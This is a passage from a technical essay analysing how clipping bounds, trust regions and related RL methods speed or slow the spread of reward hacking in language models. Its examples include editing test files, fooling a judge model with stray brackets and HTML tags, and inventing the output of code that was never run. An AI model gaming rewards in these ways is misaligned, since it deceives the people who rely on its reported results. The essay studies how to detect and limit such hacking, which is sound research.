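The difference at 2B would then have to come from the averaging or from chance. The averaging could work in either direction, because GRPO's extra weight on the tokens of short answers should favor the refusal, while DAPO's version removes that weight but also pushes harder against long answers that earn −1. The paper also attributes GRPO's resistance to dividing rewards by their spread within the group, but DAPO does the same, so this doesn't explain why the two algorithms differ.

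Even if clip-higher had been on, the experiment would be hard to apply to a rare violation, because the partial credit for "sorry" and "cannot" leads the policy towards the exact sentence without it having to find a rare behavior by chance first. The hacking rates also describe models at the end of training, so they don't show how quickly the models reached those rates. RLOO's nearly constant rate suggests a possible ceiling, because a model that refuses everything is still right to refuse the harmful requests. If DAPO's smallest model had reached that ceiling too, its final rate wouldn't show how early it did so.

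Even a comparison with the complete DAPO recipe would not isolate the effect of clip-higher, because dynamic sampling could have a larger effect on violations. Suppose answers are sampled in groups of 16, and a violation that always passes appears in 0.09% of answers. About 1.4% of groups then contain a violation. If honest answers give mixed results on 20% of prompts and all fail on the other 80%, dynamic sampling discards most of the failing groups but keeps those in which a violation passed. The share of groups with a violation rises from 1.4% to 6.8%, so a batch of the same size contains almost five times as many of them before clipping has any effect.

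No published experiment appears to vary only the upper bound in a task with a loophole. Comparing 0.2 with 0.28 would be difficult because the higher bound is expected to reduce the number of batches by about a quarter, which is hardly more than the variation between identical runs. Bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 would be easier to tell apart, since a one-token violation takes at least 67 batches with the first and 16 with the second.

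Park and colleagues' copying method might avoid most of the noise. A researcher could wait until the first rewarded violations appear, copy the model and the optimizer's state, and train each copy on the same batch with a different upper bound. Comparing the branching token's probability across the copies would then show directly whether the bound had limited the violation's growth.

### When the bound changes the final result

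Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the upper clipping bound changes the accuracy on mathematics that a long enough run would reach. This would not happen if clip-higher only made learning faster. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with many different recipes and tested it regularly on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run to separate how efficiently the recipe learns from the level at which its accuracy would flatten out.

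Many of the tested choices mainly affected efficiency, but the upper bound in DAPO's objective also changed the final level. As the bound increased, that level rose, reached a best range, and then fell. The comparison with other recipes used a bound of 0.26.

This is good evidence that the upper bound affected those runs, because a bound that no token reaches cannot change where training ends. It also weakens the argument that loosening the bound merely speeds up good and bad behavior alike. Bounds that lead to different levels of honest skill might also lead to different mixtures of honest solutions and violations. The study measured only how many problems the model solved, so it doesn't show which bound would favor violations.

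The sensitivity may depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues replaced the objective in their final recipe with DAPO's, the final level stayed within their margin of error of 0.02. They had already raised the numerical precision of the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between generating and training software. That change alone had lifted the final level from 0.52 to 0.61. Some of the earlier sensitivity may have come from clipping triggered by numerical errors, although the study did not test this.

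They also found that entropy was an unreliable guide to results. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts had almost the same entropy at each step, but the larger batches gave much better accuracy. Entropy could be similarly misleading as a measure of how much clip-higher has changed a policy.

The objective that Khatri and colleagues preferred, CISPO, goes much further than clip-higher. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it for its M1 model. Unlike PPO's clip, CISPO limits the weight on a token's gradient but never removes the gradient itself:

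gradient for a token = min(r, cap) × A × gradient of its log-probability

CISPO treats min(r, cap) as a constant when computing the gradient. For the test-editing token with A = 1.73 and a ratio of 1.3, the ordinary clip and clip-higher both give a gradient of zero, while CISPO gives the token a weight of 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25. A cap of 4 limits the weight to 6.92, but the trainer keeps raising the token's probability for as long as it uses that batch.

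CISPO therefore does not cap growth. A batch of 8,192 rollouts contains about seven examples of a violation that occurs in 0.09% of them. If each example falls in a different update and raises the branching token's log-probability by 0.10, the token's probability doubles within the batch. Under the same assumptions, it would rise by 22% with an upper clipping bound of 0.2 and by 35% with a bound of 0.28. CISPO also gives extra weight to tokens whose ratios have already risen, so its increase would be somewhat more than a doubling.

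Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 and saw no significant difference in accuracy, most likely because few tokens become four times as probable within one batch. This result is not evidence that violations would spread at the same speed with and without a growth cap. If ordinary clipping does slow violations in some runs, switching to CISPO would remove far more of that delay than raising the upper bound to 0.28.

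## What trust regions on the whole distribution would allow

Several recent methods still limit each update, but not by a fixed probability ratio. Their designers argue that one sampled token's ratio is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved, and that training should instead limit the shift in the whole next-token distribution. The two kinds of limit are similar for common tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.01%, an ordinary clip allows the probability to grow by 20% per batch, while a limit on the distribution can allow it to grow more than a thousandfold.

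### Total variation, KL divergence and the ratio

Total variation is the amount of probability that an update moves from some tokens to others:

total variation = ½ × sum over all tokens of |new probability − old probability|

KL divergence, which TRPO limits, compares the two distributions through logarithms:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

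The square of the total variation is never more than half the KL divergence, so a tight limit on KL also limits total variation.

The change in a token's probability equals its old probability times r − 1, where r is PPO's ratio. Total variation is therefore half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token in the rollout, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy estimate from a single sample.

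In their first example, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far outside any usual clip range, although the update has moved less than 0.01 of the probability. In their second, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, which is within a clip range of 0.2, although the update has moved 0.19 of the probability.

The first example also shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the rare token takes its added probability from all the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that the true total variation is 0.0099. The estimate, half of |r − 1|, is 49.5 if the rollout contains the rare token, which is 5,000 times the true value, and about 0.005 if it contains any other token, which is half the true value.

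So the ratio is a bad measure of how far a distribution has moved, but it can be better than total variation for tracking violations. If the rare token begins a violation, that violation has gone from one response in 10,000 to one in 100, and the ratio shows this increase much more clearly.

### How DPPO blocks an update

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the ratio test with a divergence test. For each token, the trainer computes the divergence between the distribution that generated the rollout and the current one. If the divergence exceeds a budget δ and the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favors, the trainer sets that token's gradient to zero. Otherwise it keeps the gradient, so DPPO, like PPO, always allows an update that moves a token back towards its old probability.

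Storing the whole distribution at every position would take too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO therefore groups all tokens except the sampled one together, so total variation is just the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well. The limit was 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, show that the total-variation version is the same as PPO with a clip that depends on the token's old probability p:

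lowest ratio = 1 − δ/p, highest ratio = 1 + δ/p

At δ = 0.15, a token with 50% probability can become 1.3 times as likely, and a token with 0.01% probability can become 1,501 times as likely.

By the same formula, a total-variation budget of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in four of their five main experiments, is never stricter than an ordinary clip of 0.2, because δ/p is at least 0.2 for every token. It allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that they give as an example of a harmful update. The KL version is stricter on common tokens and would stop that fall at about 0.92. Any advantage of the total-variation version over an ordinary clip would therefore have to come from its looser limits.

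Theory doesn't determine how large the budget should be either. Qi and colleagues prove a guarantee for language models in which the penalty is four times the largest possible reward times the total variation summed over a response. For a 1,000-token response with a reward of 0 or 1, an average total variation of 0.00025 per token brings the penalty to 1, the largest possible reward, which makes the guarantee empty.

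One experiment tested the effect of clipping on rare tokens by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, using GRPO with clip-higher, and switching the clip off for tokens below a chosen probability. Switching it off below 0.1 made the reward rise substantially faster. With the clip left on for all tokens, most of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15.

Removing only the upper bound for these tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound sped up early learning, but performance later fell as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. A trainer who keeps the upper bound to protect against violations and loosens only the lower one therefore risks the same collapse.

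Yao and colleagues object that DPPO, like PPO, does nothing to bring a token's probability back once it has crossed the boundary. Their replacement gradually reduces the gradient and reverses it beyond the budget, which pulls the probability back. In principle, this would enforce a growth cap better than a clip does. However, they report a threshold of 12.5. If that is the δ in their formula, the gradient never reverses and every token keeps at least 92% of its normal gradient, because no probability can change by more than 1.

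### Bounds that widen for rare tokens

*BandPO* derives each token's clip bounds from a divergence budget. The upper bound allows the largest increase in the token's probability that keeps the whole distribution within the budget. An increase uses the least divergence when all other tokens' probabilities shrink by the same factor, so the bound can be found by solving one equation with one unknown. For total variation, the solution is 1 + δ/p, as in DPPO. For KL, which the experiments use with a budget of 0.05, the trainer finds the bound numerically.

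How much a trust region on the whole distribution lets rare tokens grow depends heavily on the choice of divergence. *BandPO* also derives bounds for the Pearson χ² divergence, which divides each squared change by the old probability. With a budget of 0.05 for each divergence, a token with a probability of 0.01% could rise to about 5% under total variation or KL, but only to 0.23% under χ².

*DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) limits the product of r − 1 and the token's new probability. This also gives rare tokens wider bounds, but a separate rule caps every ratio at 10. DCPO clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model averaged 38.8% with DCPO, 32.1% with GRPO and 31.6% with DAPO. The gain can't be credited to the clip alone, because DCPO also changes how training computes advantages and averages over tokens.

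Fan and colleagues go furthest, proposing in July 2026 to leave positive updates unbounded. For a token with a positive advantage, they drop both the clip and the ratio, so its gradient is the advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Tokens with negative advantages keep the ordinary clip. The test-editing token with A = 1.73 and a ratio of 1.3 gets a weight of 1.73, compared with zero under the clip and 2.25 under CISPO. It keeps that weight however much its probability rises within the batch.

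### A violation at 0.01%

An ordinary clip limits a token's rise to a percentage of its old probability, while a total-variation budget lets any token gain up to the same absolute amount. The values in the tables below are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and assume that a violation depends on one token and grows as fast as the limit allows. The first table gives the highest probability at which the token still receives an upward gradient.

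| Probability before the batch | Clip, ε = 0.2 | Total variation, δ = 0.15 | KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | no limit | no limit | 97% |

Repeating the calculation for successive batches gives the minimum time for the violation to reach half of all responses:

| Limit | Batches from 0.01% | Batches from 0.001% |
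|---|---|---|
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 47 | 60 |
| Clip-higher, ε = 0.28 | 35 | 44 |
| DCPO with an upper setting of 0.2 | 7 | 8 |
| KL, δ = 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.15 | 4 | 4 |

A violation that starts ten times rarer needs 13 more batches to reach the same frequency under a ratio cap, but no extra batches under a total-variation or KL budget. If an explicit ban works mainly by making the first attempts rarer, a divergence budget removes much of the delay it adds, leaving only the longer wait for the first sampled attempt.

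Whether simple or complicated violations take over first also changes. Suppose a second violation needs two tokens at 1% each, so that it too starts at 0.01%. Under an ordinary clip, the two-token violation can take over in 24 batches and the one-token violation in 47. Under a total-variation budget of 0.15, the two-token violation can take over in 5 batches and the one-token violation in 4. The multiplicative limit, oddly, slows the simpler violation more. The additive limit avoids this, but only because it lets both violations grow much faster.

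A jump from 0.01% to 15% in one batch is very unlikely with a learning rate of one millionth, even if the trust region permits it. The token's logit would have to rise by about 7.5 if the others stayed fixed, compared with 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2. Several of Qi and colleagues' runs used 4,096 rollouts and eight optimizer steps per batch. A violation with a probability of 0.01% would appear in such a batch 0.4 times on average. Each appearance contributes directly to only one step, so neither kind of limit would usually matter while violations are this rare.

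The difference is easier to see when the token's probability is 1% and the same batch contains about 41 examples, or five per step. Suppose each step raises the token's logit by 0.1. An ordinary clip removes the gradient after two steps, at 1.22%. A total-variation budget of 0.15 keeps the gradient for all eight steps, and the token ends the batch at 2.2%. Under these assumptions, switching to the divergence budget raises growth per batch from a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. That is a large difference over several batches, though far smaller than one would expect from the first table.

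### Why designers want rare tokens to rise quickly

The designers mainly argue that correct reasoning often begins with an unlikely token. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 1% or less, or about 78 tokens in a 1,000-token answer.

*BandPO* measured how often ordinary clipping affects such tokens in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under fixed bounds, about 20% of clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had hit the upper bound. With symmetric bounds, the share reached 60% in the first 50 steps. BandPO reduced the share to almost zero, and entropy settled at about 0.2 instead of 0.02.

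The 60% figure is also some of the best evidence that an ordinary clip could slow a new violation, because it shows the upper bound acting on uncommon tokens early in training, when a policy is likely to find an easy loophole. The runs used mathematics problems and four optimizer steps per batch, so the figure isn't evidence about recipes with one step per batch.

Across four models, BandPO also raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points over GRPO and by 0.8 to 3.1 points over clip-higher. When the researchers loosened BandPO's tight bounds on common tokens to match clip-higher, average accuracy fell for every model.

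Qi and colleagues also found that the tokens clipped most often in rewarded answers included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they regard as critical for reasoning. This evidence is limited because ranking tokens by how often they are clipped favors common ones, such as "the", which is first on the list.

Their stability experiments are stronger evidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, with four optimizer steps per batch. Without a trust region, the mismatch between the generating and training software grew until performance collapsed. DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect reward.

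They then searched for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that further lowered the probability of a token in a badly scored answer after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. An ordinary clip would have blocked them too, since such a token's ratio is at most 0.5, which is below the clip's lower limit of 0.8.

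This minimal rule does not limit increases in the probability of a violation. If stability depends mainly on not pushing common tokens down too hard, trainers have little reason to keep the part of the clip that slows the growth of rare violations.

Fan and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. When they set DAPO's upper bound to infinity on Qwen3-14B-Base, training became unstable after 80 steps and the gradient's size reached 10¹³. They blame the ratio, which multiplies the gradient and grows as a rare token becomes more likely. Removing both the ratio and the clip kept training stable, and peak accuracy on AIME 2024 was 51.2%, versus 47.7% for DAPO. In the earlier twelve-method comparison, the GRPO version of their method averaged 61.3%, DPPO 59.5% and GRPO 55.8%. So removing the upper limit can cause instability, but a designer can fix that without restoring the limit.

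DPPO also raised a flawed reward faster than GRPO did. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general requests, with another model scoring the answers. DPPO had a reward of 51.3 at step 150, higher than the 45.2 that GRPO reached at step 450. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but scored worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, which they interpret as reward hacking. They didn't compare when hacking began under the two methods. But if hacking depends on how far training has pushed up a flawed reward, a method that raises the reward faster should lead to hacking in fewer steps.

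### Limits designed with reward hacking in mind

A ratio clip and a divergence budget both limit updates regardless of whether a token contributes to a hack or to the intended task. Other researchers have tried to restrict updates in ways that would hinder hacks more than they hinder learning the task.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, start from the idea that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy loses most of the reward. Their method penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. It estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient before and after a small shift of the weights along it, and taking the difference. This raised the time for one weight update from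 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

In the clearest test, Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems and a small language model judged the answers. Without regularization, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

| Correct answers on the test set | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
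| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty towards the reference model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The size of the gradient rose as hacking began, which fits the explanation. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favor a hack that lies on a flat region of the reward. Editing a test file could well be such a hack, since many different edits make the tests pass. A hack that uses brackets to fool a particular judge probably needs to be more exact.

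Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of an update instead. They first compared a clean run with one in which the model hacked its reward. For each weight matrix, they found the direction that accounted for most of the change since the start of training and measured its similarity between steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

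Trusted-direction projection begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. The trainer then extracts the main directions of the resulting weight changes, between one and ten per matrix. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to the directions that mattered most in the clean training.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Ordinary training reached a hacked reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With one trusted direction, the policy did not get there within 400 steps. With five or ten, it stayed unhacked until step 200. They also measured the true reward with the loophole removed:

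| Method | Peak | After 1 pass over the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection's peak true reward was at least as high as that of ordinary training, so it didn't delay hacking simply by slowing all learning. Gradient regularization only postponed the collapse here, which would make sense if a loophole that works every time is a flat region of the reward. The projection may work less well against violations that use the same skills as the intended task, such as editing a test file, because some of their gradient may lie along the trusted directions.

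Neither study tested its method against a different clip bound. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so changing the bound would have had no effect. Deng and colleagues compared the projection with ordinary training, gradient regularization and another method that favors flat regions, all under the same settings. The projection also used clean examples of the intended task, which clipping does not use. A fair comparison would give the clipped run the same supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning.

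## Whether slower growth changes the outcome or only delays it

Trusted-direction projection restricts the direction of an update. Deng and colleagues found that it delays exploitation of a shortcut and better preserves performance on the intended task. A growth cap limits only the size of an update and doesn't change which responses earn reward, so it may affect only how fast the model learns the behavior that the reward favors.

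### Responses as competing types

*Rate or Fate?* puts this view into mathematical form. It treats the possible responses to a prompt as types that compete for probability. In the simplest version, which biologists call replicator dynamics, a type gains share if its reward is above the current average and loses share if it is below:

growth rate of a type = step size × (its average reward − average reward of all responses)

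Take a hard version of the coding task with only two types of response. Editing the tests always passes, so its average reward is 1. Trying to repair the function honestly passes 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2. The log-odds of the violation then rise by 0.8 times the step size in every batch. Starting from 0.09% of responses, the violation spreads like this:

| | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.05 |
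|---|---|---|
| Batches to reach 50% | 88 | 176 |
| Batches to reach 99% | 146 | 291 |
| Share after 100 batches | 73% | 4.7% |
| Share in the long run | 100% | 100% |

Halving the step size doubles the time the policy takes to reach the same end point. The policy passes through the same mixtures of responses in the same order.

The equation that *Rate or Fate?* derives for GRPO has more terms. If p is the total share of wrong answers and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, then:

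change in p = −step size × J × [p(1−p)]² / σ

J is the fraction of right answers that the scoring program accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). A perfect program has J = 1, and one that accepts answers at random has J = 0. Every other term is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Scoring errors that lower J from 1 to 0.5 roughly double the training time but don't change the outcome.

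To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the rewards at random. Accuracy started at 12.8%, and after 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with J = 1, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0, and about 0.2% with J = −0.1. Accuracy rose when J was positive, changed little when J was zero, and fell when J was negative. The runs with a positive J had not reached the same accuracy by the end, and the paper does not establish whether they eventually would.

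In this framework, a penalty for moving away from the reference model changes the end point, because it pulls the log-odds back in proportion to their distance from the reference. In the two-type example with a step size of 0.1, suppose the pull is 0.008 per batch for each unit of distance. The log-odds then stop rising at a distance of 10, where 95% of responses contain the violation. With twice the pull, the violation settles at 12% of responses. A growth cap would not shift this balance, because by then the violation's tokens have stopped becoming more likely and their ratios stay near 1.

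### Random and systematic scoring errors

The index J suits random errors, where the scoring program is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A loophole is a systematic error. The program accepts one kind of wrong answer every time, so the policy can learn to produce it.

Suppose 20% of responses repair the function, 0.09% edit the tests, and the rest fail. The scoring program accepts every honest repair and only 0.11% of the wrong answers, so J is 0.999, almost perfect. If test-editing replaces the other wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0, but J never becomes negative because the program still accepts every honest repair. Under the sign rule, violations should therefore never displace honest repairs. Yet exploits did take over in the run_tests() experiments, where the reward worked the same way. One likely reason is that the theoretical model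 treats each prompt separately, whereas in training an exploit that succeeds on a hard problem also becomes more likely on easier ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic scoring errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to a perfect scoring program.

| Scoring error | Effect on true accuracy |
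|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

*Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6% with correct scoring, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error, and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two errors have the same form but differ in the behavior that comes with each word. A model can open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem as usual, but to include "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

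Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect scoring program would have given to all responses containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. One test halved the range of wrong answers that the program accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct number. This lowered the initial false-positive rate and therefore raised J, but training went worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

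Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded during training, but this may not hold for a violation such as test-editing, which is also rare at first and conflicts with the task. The phrases in that experiment came from 5% to 15% of the base model's outputs, and the models could learn to solve the problems honestly about 90% of the time. The run_tests() loophole was far rarer at the start and still took over.

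### When hacked responses gain share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how hacks grow without assuming that errors are random. They define a hack as a wrong response that the scoring program accepts, and they assume that the program also accepts every correct response. Here p is the share of all responses that the program accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The reward depends only on p, so it can rise while q rises.

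Correctness falls while the reward rises if, at some point in training:

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the loss from more of the accepted responses being hacks, and the right side is the gain from more responses being accepted. Suppose p is 60% and q is 30%, so 42% of all responses are correct. If p rises to 62% and q rises to 34%, the reward improves but the share of correct responses falls to 40.9%.

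A second condition determines whether q grows at all. Let h, g and n be the average gradients of log-probability for hacks, correct responses and rejected responses, which are the directions in weight space that make each group more likely. The hacked share grows exactly when:

(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows as hacks make up more of the accepted responses.

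This condition does not include the step size, which supports the view that a smaller step changes only the speed. The outcome can still depend on how common hacks already are, because the condition depends on q. For example, if the leakage is −0.3 × |h − g|², the hacked share shrinks when it is below 30% and grows when it is above 30%. This threshold moves during training because all three gradients change.

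In simulations with small policies, the result depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. When the share was 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising for as long as the simulation ran.

They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The reward checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a hint that had the last pair right and the rest wrong, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the scoring program accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share of accepted responses rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and rose in all five repeated runs.

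This is clear evidence that a hack can displace correct answers that earn the same reward. It doesn't show how rare violations grow, because supervised training had already taught the model to copy the hint in more than half of its accepted responses. Clipping had no effect, because each batch got at most one optimizer step. Hacks rose from 39% to 97% of all responses, growing by an average of 4.7% per round, so a 20% cap would probably have made little difference.

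### Weak tests without a spreading violation

Some wrong answers that earn reward do not become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small language models on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public collection. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a replacement set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

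In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This difference was within the noise. After 400 steps, accuracy on new problems was 0.2 percentage points lower with the weak tests. The share was also flat in one of the other two models and fell slightly in the third.

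Zhang then ran those two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The result is fairly strong for one model, but for the other, a rise of about four points would have gone undetected 63% of the time.

This is partly because a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor it. But the hint-copying hack took over despite equal rewards. One likely reason is that copying a hint works on every prompt, while the wrong programs had little in common. Among programs with the most common exercise-specific error, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

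Zhang notes that J was positive in these runs, which implies that wrong programs would not multiply and would eventually die out. They did not multiply, but in two of the three models they persisted. Test-editing is more like the hint than like these programs, because one simple method works on many problems.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

The long-run share in the two-type example matters only if training continues for long enough. The two runs use different step sizes, and after 100 batches the violation's share is 73% in the faster run and 4.7% in the slower one. If training stops there, the slower run produces a much better policy, even though both runs would approach the same share with more training.

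Whether a trainer gains anything from this depends on how training ends. Suppose a limit slows honest learning and the violation equally, so that everything takes twice as long:

| | Ordinary training | With the limit | Honest passes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | Step 100 | Step 200 | 55% | 5% |
| Later policy | Step 200 | Step 400 | 60% | 30% |

If the trainer stops when 90% of responses pass the tests, the runs with and without the limit both end at the later policy, which has a 30% violation rate. The limit has doubled the amount of training and prevented no violations. If the trainer always stops at step 200, the run with the limit ends at the earlier policy, which has a 5% violation rate.

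The trainer could have got the same policy as the slowed run by stopping ordinary training at step 100, with half the compute. A limit that slows everything equally has the same effect as early stopping but uses more compute. It helps mainly when someone set the number of steps in advance without knowing when the violation would spread.

A limit that slows the violation more than it slows the intended learning is useful under either rule. With a target score, the policy has to get more of that score through the intended behavior. The prompt orders that Deng and colleagues chose with SimHack are the best example, since they delayed hacking without slowing the intended learning.

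There is good evidence that the stopping point matters. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers added eight biases to a language model that scored answers. The policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Stopping every run at 60 steps would have prevented all six exploits.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping directly by training Llama2-7B using rewards from a learned model of human preferences and stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, this gave substantially better results than training without the detector, and better results than a KL penalty. DeepSeek also limited how long it trained on preference-based rewards, using them only for the last 400 steps of a training stage.

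Neither result involved a change to the clip. The closest evidence is an experiment on random scoring errors, cited in *Checking the Checkers*, that compared training with and without clipping for a fixed number of passes over the data. Accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with clipping. This suggests that clipping can affect the outcome of a fixed-length run, but it doesn't show that clipping keeps violations down, because a policy can't exploit random errors.

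### Time to notice and repair

A delay also gives people more time to find the violation and change the reward. In the two-type example, suppose a reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen rollouts from each batch and recognizes any test edit in them. With the larger step size, the reviewer can expect to see one by batch 22, which leaves 66 batches before violations reach half of all responses. With the smaller step size, the reviewer can expect to see one by around batch 30, which leaves 146. Halving the speed more than doubles the time to respond because the reviewer sees the violation only about 8 batches later.

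The extra time gained from slower growth has no value if nobody reads the rollouts. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients of training alone whether any accepted response is wrong, because the same records would result if every accepted response were correct. Detecting hacks therefore requires independent information about correctness, such as a person's judgment or a program that compares the test file before and after each rollout.

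That information can be incomplete. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct each update. Final correctness was 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 2.2% without any checks. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that an auditing agent, which wasn't told about the biased judge, flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited one.

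Once people find a violation, they can change its reward. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 whenever they detected cheating in the Countdown puzzles. Cheating fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

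We can use the competing-types model to estimate how large a penalty needs to be. In the two-type example, the violation earns 0.8 more than an honest attempt on average. A penalty of 0.75 would slow the violation's growth to a sixteenth of the original rate but not reverse it, while a penalty of 1 would make its share fall. The penalty has to be larger for harder problems.

A repair may also work less well if it comes late or is only partial. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed scoring program with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this once every 10 steps largely fixed the errors that had caused a plateau. With the "python" error, it only slightly slowed the collapse in accuracy, and they had to use the perfect program on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.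 A policy might similarly learn to both repair the function and edit the tests.

Researchers have shown that detection and repair can work, but not that clipping provides the time for them. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. A delay helps most when finding and fixing a loophole takes about as long as the violation takes to spread. If a fix takes weeks and the whole run takes days, pausing the run is better than slowing it.

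### Giving honest solutions a head start

A smaller step size can't change which type wins in the competing-types model, because it slows every type by the same proportion. Clipping, by contrast, removes gradient only from tokens that have reached the bound, so it can hold back a fast-growing violation without affecting slower honest learning.

Suppose honest repairs start at 20% of responses and grow by 10% per batch, while test edits start at 0.09% and would grow by 50% per batch without a cap. Without a cap, either could become dominant after about 16 batches. Capping growth at 20% per batch doesn't affect honest repairs, which reach 92% by then, but test edits reach only 1.7%. Almost every response now passes the tests, so training does little to increase either behavior, and in this example the cap has changed which one dominates.

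The growth rates in this example are invented, but there is some evidence that an early lead matters. In the simulations by Moya and colleagues, a lower starting share of hacks led to better outcomes. *Rate or Fate?* proves that when several types earn the same reward on a prompt, GRPO eventually settles on the one that was most common at the start. If that holds for a violation and an honest repair that both pass, GRPO will settle on the honest repair on prompts where it starts out more common.

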